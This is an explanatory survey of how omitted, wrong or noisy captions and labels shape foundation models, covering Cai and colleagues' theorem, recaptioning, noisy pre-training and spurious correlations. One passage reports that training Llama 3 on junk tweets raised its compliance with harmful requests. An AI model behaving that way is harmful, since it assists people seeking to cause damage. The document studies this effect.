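Cai and colleagues give an example in which the image and caption share three properties: shape, size and colour. The picture shows a large black cat, and the caption is "A cat that is red color". The caption omits the size and misstates the colour, so only the shape is reliable. They call omission "selection bias" and misstatement "perturbation bias", although neither concerns which examples enter the data. In the terms used for wrong labels, the colour has a noisy label and the size has no label.

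The functions *g* must be smooth and invertible, so one could in principle recover every shared property from the image. A dog below deck would violate this assumption.

### Why a misstatement is not an intervention

Writing "red" under a picture of a black cat has different consequences from intervening to change the cat's colour. Suppose that in a collection of rendered scenes, the colour of a spotlight influences the colour of the background. An intervention that makes the spotlight red also changes the background. If somebody only writes "red spotlight" under the unchanged picture, the background stays as it was, and the rest of the caption still describes it correctly.

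A large set of wrong captions therefore can't replace a set of experiments, because it contains no information about what changing the spotlight would do. The analysis is also easier because an error in the text has no further effects, so Cai and colleagues' result holds for any causal graph among the properties.

### The theorem

Cai and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified objective instead of the loss that developers use. With *f*ₓ for the image encoder and *f*ₜ for the text encoder, the simplified objective is

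$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x)-f_t(t)\rVert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f_x(x))+H(f_t(t))\big)$$

The first term is zero when every image has the same representation as its caption. *H* is entropy, which is highest when the representations spread evenly over the available space. Like the mismatched pairs in the ordinary loss, this second part stops the encoders from giving everything the same representation.

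Suppose that the encoders are flexible enough and output as many numbers as there are reliable properties. The theorem states that at every global minimum of this objective there is a smooth function *h* such that, with probability 1,

$$f_x(x) = f_t(t) = h(s_R), \qquad \det J_h(s_R) \neq 0$$

The representation depends only on the properties that captions reliably describe. The condition on *J*, the matrix of *h*'s derivatives, means that any small change in those properties changes the representation.

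In the cat example, the image and its caption have identical representations at the minimum of the loss. The caption would be the same for a small cat, so its representation can't depend on size, and neither can the image's. Captions for the same image sometimes say "black" and sometimes "red", and the image's representation has to equal the representations of both, so it can't encode colour either. It also excludes camera noise, which affects only the image, and writing style, which affects only the caption. It keeps shape, because discarding that too would lower the entropy.

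### How far the theorem reaches

Cai and colleagues point out that the simplified objective and the ordinary loss need not have the same minimum, a difference that matters most when errors are rare. The simplified objective's perfect solution allows no disagreement between the image and caption representations, so under the theorem the representation omits colour even if only one caption in a thousand gets it wrong. Under the ordinary loss, a colour word that is nearly always right still helps to identify the right caption, so a real model would probably keep colour in its representation.

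Recovery is also only local, meaning that the representation distinguishes between similar values of a property but may be the same for two very different values. Similarly, a clock face distinguishes 3:00 from 3:01 but not 3 a.m. from 3 p.m. Cai and colleagues claimed full recovery in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the claim after constructing a counterexample of this kind.

Under the theorem, properties that captions omit can still be partly inferred from properties they include. If captions never give an animal's size but reliably give its species, anyone with the representation can guess that an elephant is bigger than a cat. The representation contains no further information about size, such as whether a particular cat is large for a cat.

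Finally, in the model, every caption omits the same properties. Real captions are less consistent. For example, one owner in twenty may mention that the boat is red. Cai and colleagues leave such random omissions to future work.

### Tests with known captions

Testing the theorem requires knowing which properties the captions give, so Cai and colleagues generated the captions themselves. Their simulations had ten shared properties and used an ordinary contrastive loss. After training, they tried to predict each property from the representation and measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In one experiment, the text gave six properties reliably, misstated two and omitted two. The table shows the results for the image representations.

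| Properties | *R*² when properties are independent | *R*² when properties are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Six given reliably | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two misstated | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.57 and 0.68 |
| Two omitted | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Image-only factors | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the properties were independent, recovery was almost perfect for those the text gave reliably and almost zero for the rest. The right-hand column shows how much one can guess from correlations alone.

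The second test used MPI3D-Complex, which has 460,800 real photographs of objects with seven independently varying factors. Template captions described up to five of these factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height and the background colour. A classifier generally predicted the reliably described factors from the representation but did poorly on the others. This is useful support because the theorem assumes continuous factors, while these take a few distinct values.

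Causal3DIdent is a set of rendered scenes whose properties are causally linked. For example, the spotlight influences the background, and an object's position influences its colour. When the captions gave only the object's shape, only the shape was predictable. When they also gave its horizontal position, its colour became partly predictable, although no caption had mentioned it.

None of these tests shows what happens when captions are only occasionally wrong. In the simulations, the text misstated each unreliable property three times out of four. In MPI3D-Complex, the procedure replaced the word for an unreliable factor with a random choice 90% of the time. Size has only two values, so the caption gave the right size 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Web captions that mention a size are presumably right far more often.

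### Why more captions of the same kind do not help

The theorem describes encoders trained on unlimited data, so adding more data from the same source does not remove the problem. If the captions omit a property, a collection ten times as large omits it too, and the best representation stays the same. Similarly, when labels were wrong, more files only made the wrong estimate more certain.

Kamath and colleagues looked for this effect in OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about images, such as whether a cup is on, under, left of or right of a plate. The table shows the results, in percent, for a small model and a much larger one.

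| Skill | Share of LAION-2B captions (estimate) | Guessing | ViT-B/32 (small) | ViT-H/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.7 | 11.1 | 43.4 | 60.0 |
| Before or after an event | 0.2 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Spatial relations | 0.1 | 25.0 | 30.6 | 26.0 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

The scores for negation are below chance because the models tend to ignore the word "not" and choose properties the image does have. Across 32 models with different sizes and amounts of training data, only counting improved much with scale. Counting is also the skill that appears most often in captions, which fits the explanation, although the test images for counting came from the models' own training data. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered three of the four scores, so the omissions are not specific to English.

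Models that generate text about images did better. OpenAI's o1, since superseded, reached 97.6% on spatial relations and 64.7% on negation. Its training data are secret, so these scores don't show which of its differences from models like CLIP mattered. Kamath and colleagues mention a competing explanation for the failures of CLIP-like models, that contrastive training is too easy. If "cup" and "plate" are enough to identify the right caption in the batch, the model doesn't need to learn which is on top, even when the caption includes that information.

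Cai and colleagues made a broader comparison using LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million pairs. They listed 146 concepts in 15 groups and measured what share of the captions mention each one. On average, 2.16% of captions mention a given colour and 1.63% a given everyday object, but 0.0118% mention a given type of post-processing, such as a sepia filter, and 0.0003% a given stereotype. They then collected up to 200 pictures per concept from the photo site Flickr and tested two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Both recognised animals and objects better than emotions and character traits.

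Cai and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive. Emotions are harder to identify in a picture than elephants, and people may disagree about whether a face looks "thoughtful". The percentages also don't measure omission. Most captions without the word "zebra" belong to pictures without a zebra, so measuring omission would require counting the pictures that do contain one.

### Rewriting the captions

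If captions omit too much, a developer can have a model write new ones, which is called recaptioning. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, this is now standard practice for image generators. Li and colleagues recaptioned all 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B with a captioning model built on LLaMA-3. The new captions averaged 49 words, and the team trained CLIP models on different mixtures of old and new captions. The table shows the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and how often they found the right COCO picture for a description, both in percent.

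| Share of original captions | ImageNet classification | Finding the COCO picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7 | 37.7 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 42.7 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 40.5 |
| 0% | 36.0 | 34.1 |

Mixing original and new captions improved retrieval by up to five points, but using new captions alone almost halved classification accuracy. To explain the drop, Li and colleagues only cite other work in which fine-tuning CLIP directly on long texts made it worse. The kingbird example suggests another reason. Its new caption describes a small bird with grey and yellow feathers and a black beak, but no longer gives the species. Captioning models also leave things out, including names that the photographer knew, and ImageNet tests whether a model can recognize what those names refer to.

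Captioning models also hallucinate details. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, evaluated 1,000 of the LLaMA-3 captions and found that only 29.7% were free of invented content. About a quarter of all the details were wrong, or between one and two per caption. In the theorem's terms, rewriting captions moves properties out of the omitted group, but an inaccurate captioner moves some of them into the misstated group.

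Zhang and colleagues reduced these errors in two stages. They first fine-tuned a captioning model on descriptions that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected. They told GPT-4o to take names from the original caption if the image supported them, which addresses the kingbird problem. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse captions, drawing new pairs from the improved model whenever progress stalled. The share of captions without invented content rose from 48.3% to 77.9%. A model pre-trained on the new captions did at least 6.2% better across 15 tasks than one trained on the same images with their alt text. *BioCAP* (2025), which captions pictures of species, similarly gives the captioning model biological knowledge to keep it from inventing features.

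Errors in machine-written captions are worst for the properties that people omit. Kamath and colleagues examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5, an open model. GPT-4 had written much of this data under instructions to include counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the texts, but only 6.0% actually counted something visible. In COCO's human-written captions, the figures were 10.8% and 10.4%. Many of GPT-4's mistakes were wrong counts, or "left" where it should have written "right". A captioning model that never learned to count from web captions can't add correct counts to them.

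Longer captions are not always better for contrastive training. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TIPSv2* that detailed captions alone made the matching task too easy, because almost any one detail identifies the image, so they combined web captions with both short and detailed machine captions. Varied captions seem to help more than additional image-caption pairs. In Huangfu, Wang and Wang's *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025), the captioning model wrote from several viewpoints, such as a composition analyst's. A CLIP model trained on a million of these pairs found the right COCO match 64.1% of the time, 2.8 points more than the best earlier model trained on five million synthetic pairs. Using several captions per image also helps, although *MobileCLIP2* (2025) reports that in earlier work with five captions per image, the first one or two brought most of the gain.

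The trade-off between retrieval and classification persists. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), training on Facebook and Instagram videos with machine captions instead of users' own greatly improved retrieval but made classification worse. The developers suspected repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the captions, and had a language model rewrite them. Machine captions could also have hurt classification by leaving out names that users included because they knew what they had filmed.

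### Leaving unstable properties out

Omission can also be useful. Suppose a developer wants a model that recognises boats in any country, but the backgrounds vary between countries. It follows from the theorem that if the captions omit or misstate exactly the properties whose distribution changes, and describe all the others reliably, the representation depends only on the stable properties. The developer could therefore delete every mention of the background from the captions, which is much easier than editing the photographs.

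Cai and colleagues tried this in simulations. They trained a classifier on the representations, with labels that depended on the first five of the ten properties, and then gave the ninth and tenth extreme values. The classifier was more accurate on the changed data when the captions had left out suitable properties. On unchanged data, however, representations trained on more of the properties better predicted quantities that depended on those properties.

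The earlier method *CLAP* (2023) applies the same idea to a CLIP model that is already trained. It fine-tunes the representation on text prompts that vary in style but not in content, so that style becomes an unreliable signal and the representation stops encoding it. Cai and colleagues cite its gains in zero-shot classification and resistance to adversarial images as evidence that deliberate mismatch can help.

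There is much less evidence for deliberate omission than for rewriting, which developers have tried on a billion images. Omission also requires knowing beforehand which properties are unstable and being sure that the task doesn't need them. Even then, deleting words may not be enough. The theorem describes a perfect minimum of the loss, at which a single boat on land in a million pictures would count against an encoder that uses water as a sign of a boat. In actual training, the loss would hardly penalise such an encoder, because it would match nearly every caption correctly. Trained models therefore have to be tested on images to find out whether they rely on backgrounds.

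The two remedies have opposite effects. The rewritten kingbird caption mentions the soft green background that the photographer had left out, which encourages the model to represent it. This helps people search for birds against green backgrounds, but it may cause errors when they classify birds in a desert. A foundation model has to support both uses, and any property its developers remove in pre-training is missing from every model adapted from it. It seems safer to pre-train on full captions and then, once the task is known, remove unstable properties during fine-tuning, as CLAP does.

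## How errors in pre-training data affect later tasks

Most remedies for wrong labels, biased clicks and poor captions require access to the training data. A clothing shop that adapts a released foundation model to sort its own photographs usually can't use these remedies, because developers often keep pre-training data secret and retraining the model would cost too much. If the shop rents the model through an online service, it can't change the model's weights either.

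The labels for a later task may be perfect, but the pre-trained model learned from other people's labels and captions, some of which were wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem noisy model learning. The model's users need to know whether those errors affect their task and whether they can compensate for them.

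### Adding errors on purpose

Chen and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, repeatedly on the same pictures and varied only the number of errors. In ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, they changed 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels to another class chosen at random. In YFCC15M, a set of 15 million image–caption pairs, they swapped captions between random pairs until the same shares were wrong. *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, added a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, and 12 million more pairs from the CC12M dataset.

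The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The models trained on captions had to classify the pictures zero-shot.

| Errors added | ResNet-50, labels | ViT-B-16, labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B-16, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96 | 78.70 | 32.64 | 45.43 |
| 5% | 79.18 | 78.13 | 30.86 | 44.10 |
| 10% | 78.61 | 77.19 | 29.54 | 43.22 |
| 20% | 76.27 | 74.67 | 27.72 | 40.48 |
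| 30% | 73.11 | 68.12 | 26.53 | 38.57 |

When 30% of the labels were wrong, ResNet-50 lost about 7 points and the transformer lost more than 10. These losses are modest because, with uniform noise, the correct label is still the most likely one for most pictures.

For the later tasks, Chen and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features. In 14 "familiar" tasks, such as recognising pets, cars or land use in satellite images, the classifier's training and test pictures came from the same source. In the shifted tasks, the classifier learned 345 classes from either photographs or sketches and was tested on pictures in other styles, such as paintings and clip art. For the models trained on captions, they also trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on six variants of it.

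### Why released models are a poor comparison

Comparing models that already exist would take less compute, but the results could be misleading. Chen and colleagues tested five such models for another purpose. With a linear classifier, a model trained on LAION-2B, an uncurated web collection, scored 66.9% on the shifted tasks, while a model trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 50.9%. This gap doesn't establish that messy web data makes models more reliable, because the LAION-2B model is also 1.5 times as large, and it learned from captions instead of class labels and from many more pictures.

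The developer's resources are a plausible confounder here:

errors in the data ← resources → size of model and dataset → accuracy

A developer with a large budget can collect billions of web pages, which brings in more errors, and can also train a bigger model. Changing 10% of the labels at random is an intervention, written do(errors = 10%), that removes the arrow from budget to errors in the causal graph. Since the images, network and training recipe stay the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the changed labels or from chance differences between training runs.

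Each changed label adds a wrong example and removes a correct one, so the intervention combines two changes. At 30% noise, the network has 30% fewer correct labels to learn from. A further run that deleted the pictures with changed labels would separate the two effects.

### Better on familiar tasks, worse after a shift

On the familiar tasks, networks pre-trained with 5% or 10% errors did better on average than the network without added errors, but accuracy declined as the noise increased further. On the shifted tasks, accuracy fell with the first 5% of errors and kept falling as more were added. The same classifier could show both effects. When trained on photographs with features from the 5% network, it did better than its clean counterpart on new photographs but worse on the other kinds of picture.

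The gains seem to be small. When Chen and colleagues used the ResNet-50 networks to locate objects in COCO photographs, one standard detector had an average precision of 38.5 with no added errors, 38.6 with 5% or 10%, and 37.9 with 30%. The largest gain from 5% errors among the four detection and segmentation methods was half a point. They trained the linear classifiers with three random seeds, but this does not measure chance differences between pre-training runs. But the pattern appeared in both networks and with both labels and captions, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

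Whatever the size of the gain, the combination could mislead the clothing shop, because people usually choose a model by testing it on held-out pictures from their own collection. On that test, the model pre-trained on data with 5% errors could look slightly better, and the shop would discover its weakness only when the shop's pictures changed.

Retraining more of the network reduced the differences. Chen and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains small modules inserted into a frozen network, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. After full fine-tuning, the differences were no longer prominent for ResNet-50 but remained significant for the transformer. Someone who can train only a linear classifier is therefore the most exposed to errors in the pre-training data.

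### What noise does to the features

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features the networks produce. They put the features for a dataset into a matrix with one row per picture, and decomposed it into directions. Each direction has a singular value *σ*, which measures how strongly the features extend along it. If *pᵢ* is a direction's share of the sum of all singular values, with the largest first, their two measures are

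$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\log p_1$$

The first, singular value entropy, is high when the features spread evenly over many directions. The second is high when the leading direction has a small share. For example, if there are only three directions, with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the measures are 0.64 and 0.22. If the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the measures rise to 1.09 and 0.92.

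Adding errors raised both measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs extra directions to fit labels that don't match the pictures. A few extra directions give a later classifier more useful information, which would explain the gains on familiar tasks, while further ones mostly record the noise. Citing earlier work, they also argue that the leading direction carries the information that transfers best to new kinds of picture, so accuracy on those pictures falls as that direction's share shrinks.

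This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Changing the labels in the experiment changed both the spectrum and the accuracy. This could happen because the errors reduced accuracy through the spectrum, or because they affected the spectrum and accuracy separately. Testing the explanation would require changing the spectrum without changing the pre-training labels.

### Adjusting features without the original data

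Their repair method, NMTune, comes close to such a test. It passes the frozen features *F* through a small trainable network to produce new features *Z*, and adds three penalties to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}})$$

The MSE term keeps *Z* close to *F*, so the model retains what it learned in pre-training. The COV term discourages different features from carrying the same information, which spreads them over more directions. The SVD term increases the share of the leading direction. None of these terms requires access to the pre-training data or the model's weights.

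NMTune removed the advantage of slight noise among the deliberately corrupted networks, so the network without added errors became the best on familiar tasks. It also narrowed the gaps on shifted tasks but did not close them. The results support the spectrum-based explanation, although NMTune changes several properties of the features at once.

The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the five released models on the shifted tasks. The middle column shows results with the small network but without the penalties.

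| Model and pre-training data | Linear classifier | Small network | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, JFT-300M | 44.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| ResNetv2-152x2, ImageNet-21K | 40.8 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet-21K | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| ConvNext-L, LAION-2B | 66.9 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B | 66.9 | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The penalties raised the small network's score by 0.7 to 1.9 points. That is useful to someone adapting a model, but it does not show that NMTune repaired damage from errors, because nobody knows how these models would have performed with clean pre-training data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, training classifiers to be less sensitive to small changes in the features. This raised accuracy not only on networks pre-trained with noise but also on models they regarded as clean,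 including Llama 3.

### How closely random errors resemble web errors

Web captions more often leave out the same properties of a picture than describe a different picture, as a randomly swapped caption does. These consistent omissions do not average out over millions of pairs, whereas random swaps largely do because their errors have no consistent direction. Labeling errors on the web also occur mostly between similar classes, such as shirts and coats.

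Chen and colleagues tested partly systematic errors by changing labels only in the ImageNet classes that correspond to CIFAR-100 classes, at rates of up to 10%. Slight noise still helped on tasks unrelated to those classes. On related tasks, accuracy began to fall at a lower noise rate, and performance on the shifted tasks was worse at every noise rate. This suggests that experiments with uniform noise understate the harm to classes in which errors are concentrated. Within the affected classes, however, the team still chose which images to mislabel at random, regardless of how hard they were to recognise.

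Chen and colleagues use "0%" to mean that they added no errors, but ImageNet already contains some wrong labels, and the captions in YFCC15M come from the web. Their experiments therefore measure the effect of adding errors to data that already has an unknown number of them. Their largest dataset had 27 million pairs, while current web collections have billions.

### Random text and rejected web pages

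A language model's training text supplies its own labels, because each word serves as the label for the words before it. Ru and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with random tokens. The random tokens imitate the gibberish that web crawlers collect when they decode a page incorrectly. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%.

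Their explanation is that gibberish and ordinary text have no contexts in common. The words "The capital of France is" never occur in a random string, so random strings provide no evidence about the word that follows them. The model has to use some of its capacity to recognise gibberish, but its other predictions can stay the same. A wrong image label, by contrast, is attached to a real picture and competes directly with the right label. Its equivalent in text would be a fluent page stating that the capital of France is Lyon.

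On four text classification tasks, a linear classifier averaged 71.2% accuracy without noise in the pre-training data and 71.3% with 20% uniformly random tokens. Accuracy fell to 69.8% when the same share of random tokens came from a narrow range of the vocabulary, even though that model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with uniform noise. Ru and colleagues conclude that loss alone does not predict performance on later tasks. But the drop disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier with a small network, so the features probably still contained the information. They also found that added noise slightly improved predictions on text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the opposite of its effect on shifted images.

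In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added random strings, or other web pages with their words shuffled, to 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. Small models performed worse with the added text, but the gap closed as models grew. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times as long as the original, and even then its loss was still falling. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, and a large enough model can learn from that without imitating the word order.

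Mohri and colleagues also tested pages that real filters reject, comparing unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. The rejected pages may resemble the examples of low-quality web text in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), which are mostly templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments that read like advertisements. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave the lowest loss after enough training.

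Part of the reason is that the strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which a model soon exhausts, while the rejected pages offered new material. Developers who can use the whole web do not yet face this scarcity. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filters might become worthwhile once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their formula, that is enough for a trillion-parameter model to make about 700 passes through the entire pool.

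They say that false text that looks exactly like good text could do harm at any scale, an exception that fits Ru and colleagues' explanation. They did not find large amounts of such text in Common Crawl, but they measured how well models predict text, which is an insensitive test for false statements.

### Training on junk tweets

Results were worse when the poor text came last. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained finished language models further on Twitter posts. The junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers then trained every model on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers to restore its ability to follow requests.

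The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The first column is the percentage of school science questions the model answered correctly when working step by step, and the second is the percentage correct on finding information in long texts. The third is a score from 0 to 100 for how far the model complied with harmful requests.

| Extra training text | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
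|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk, 80% control | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk, 50% control | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk, 20% control | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Junk tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| C4, a filtered collection of web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

The comparison with C4 shows what further training does by itself. On the science questions, C4 accounts for about half of the 20-point drop that followed junk tweets. On long texts, it accounts for less than 4 of 23 points, so most of that damage is due to the tweets. The other three models, from the Qwen family, were less sensitive. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.0% on the science questions after control tweets and 83.5% after junk tweets.

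Most of the extra mistakes arose because the model answered without any reasoning. It did so in 75% of its failures after training on junk tweets, compared with 30% after training on tweets selected only for being short. Popularity therefore seems to matter as well as length, but it comes with other differences, such as the junk tweets being angrier and more negative than the controls. The intervention was the choice of one set of tweets over another, so it shows that the junk set did more harm, but not which of its properties was responsible.

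Xing and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage. They increased the number of instruction examples to 50,000, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, but the model still scored 17 points below the original on the science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less. They conclude that the damage is persistent. This is true of the treatments they tried, but those used very little data by the standards of pre-training.

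These results probably differ from Mohri and colleagues' because of the amount and timing of the poor text. Their models trained on poor text alongside ordinary text throughout. In the Twitter experiment, the model trained on junk last, just before instruction tuning, and mixing the junk with 80% control tweets removed nearly all of its extra effect. A developer who updates a finished model on a stream of social media posts has more reason to worry than one whose original crawl included some.

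### The argument for catastrophic inheritance

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, use the term "catastrophic inheritance" for serious harm on later tasks that originates in flawed pre-training data. Their argument is that web collections are too large to clean completely, that models learn the flaws, and that adapted models inherit them. Fine-tuning may then hide a flaw without removing it, and the adapter cannot retrain the model. Besides wrong labels, they include duplicated, unbalanced, private and toxic material. They write the harm as

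$$\text{CI} = g\big(D_{\text{down}},\, f(D_{\text{up}}, M, A_{\text{up}}),\, A_{\text{down}}\big)$$

where *f* is the model that results from pre-training data *D*ᵤₚ, architecture *M* and training method *A*ᵤₚ, and the other two terms are the later task's data and the method of adaptation.

The image experiments support the claim that flaws persist and can stay hidden. Errors in pre-training affected the transformer even after full fine-tuning, and a few errors could improve results on familiar tests while worsening them after a shift. But "catastrophic" is too strong for the random errors, since 5% wrong labels lowered ImageNet results by less than a point. The position paper also lists it as a general finding that noisy labels in pre-training always hurt performance under a shift. This was true in the image experiments but not for random text, which slightly improved predictions on arXiv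 and Wikipedia.

Whether scaling up can overcome flaws in the data seems to depend on the flaw. In the paper, larger models learned to ignore gibberish, but larger CLIP models did no better on the spatial relations that captions leave out.

Flawed pre-training data can sometimes make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained billion-parameter models on C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25%, training two models at each step. Because they kept the amount of C4 constant, a loss of clean data cannot explain the results. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models produced more toxic text, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly, which made it easier to suppress. When Li and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations away from toxicity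 during text generation, models trained with a moderate share of 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone.

This result is consistent with the formula for catastrophic inheritance, because the harm depends on the method of adaptation as well as on the data. But the opposite result would be equally consistent with it, so someone adapting a model can't use the formula to predict whether a particular flaw will matter.

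## What makes a correlation spurious

Data can mislead a model even when all the labels are correct and the captions complete. For example, a classifier can learn to tell camels from cows by the sand or grass under them, and then misclassify a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between sand and camels a spurious correlation, but they disagree on what the term means.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises from chance or a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails to generalise to new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that using it does harm (28%), or that a person would not use it (18%).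 Bell and Wang also noticed that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say which data a model should generalise to. This is a serious gap, because any correlation would fail on some imaginable data.

### Naming the changes

Let *A* be a feature such as the background, and *Ỹ* the recorded label, which may or may not be correct. The correlation between them is spurious relative to a set of changes $\mathcal{Q}$ if

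$$P_{\text{train}}(\tilde{Y} \mid A) \neq P_{\text{train}}(\tilde{Y}) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{Q}(\tilde{Y} \mid A) \neq P_{\text{train}}(\tilde{Y} \mid A) \text{ for some } Q \in \mathcal{Q}$$

A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if the feature predicts the label in the training data and at least one of the changes being considered alters that relation. In practice, this matters only when the relation changes enough to spoil predictions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, also start by stating which changes they consider, and they exclude changes in how common each label is. Such a change alters the predictions from every feature, including good ones.

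Whether a correlation is spurious depends on which changes are considered, so a definition has to specify them. Suppose 10% of patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu and 10% of the others have a fever. A patient with a fever then has flu with probability 0.47. Fever does not cause flu, and lowering a patient's temperature does not cure it. But a doctor at another hospital can use the same figure if flu is as common there and fever occurs at the same rates in patients with and without flu, so the correlation is not spurious relative to a change of hospital. Now suppose patients start taking paracetamol before they come in, and only 10% of those with flu still have a fever on arrival. That is the same rate as among patients without flu, so fever no longer gives any information about who has flu, and the correlation is spurious relative to this change.

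Even two variables with no effect on each other can have a dependable relation. Bell and Wang's example is the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Brightness would be a reasonable predictor of the tide for as long as there is a moon. (Invariant prediction, a family of training methods, searches for relations that stay the same across environments.)

The opposite extreme is to call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) compares this definition with several others. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests it on the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Word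 counts alone can't distinguish the two cases, and Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the subject.

A lack of correlation can mislead too. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"), the word "delicious" alone may not predict whether a review is positive, even though replacing it with "disgusting" would reverse the meaning of the sentence.

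### Correct labels, misleading cues

Random label noise is a different problem from spurious correlation, which can be strongest when every label is correct. If annotators sometimes mix up camels and cows regardless of the background, for example, sand becomes a weaker predictor of the label "camel".

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open language models on multiple-choice questions. All the training answers were correct, but the correct option always had "(Reward: 5)" beside it and the others had "(Reward: 0)". When they moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without the annotation. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect, so the word's meaning did not matter. With no annotation in the prompt, the models still answered 72% to 78%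 of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The same study distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. In an experiment with four-option science questions, a model trained on annotations that always marked the correct option followed a misplaced annotation on 94.6% of questions. When the annotations were correct only half of the time in training, which is still better than chance, the figure was 5.3%. The training set is enough to measure the correlation, but measuring reliance requires changing the model's input, for example by moving the annotation. For images, one can change the background, or compare photographs of the same species on usual and unusual backgrounds, as the CounterAnimal dataset does.

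### Three causal origins

Veitch and colleagues describe two ways in which a feature and a label become correlated without either affecting the other, a common cause and selection. A third is that whoever writes the label uses the feature. For camels and cows, the graphs are

common cause: background ← location → animal → label

selection: background → posted online ← animal → label

labeller: background → label ← animal

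The common cause is the same as for boats and planes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) draw a similar graph for dogs in water, which a classifier may mistake for drakes. Correlations in text can also have common causes. Veitch and colleagues suggest that people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more likely to mark other reviews as helpful. A cheerful tone would then predict "helpful" votes without causing them.

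A dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews is an example of selection. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high score in the dataset, even if the average horror film is no better than the average romantic comedy.

### What people post

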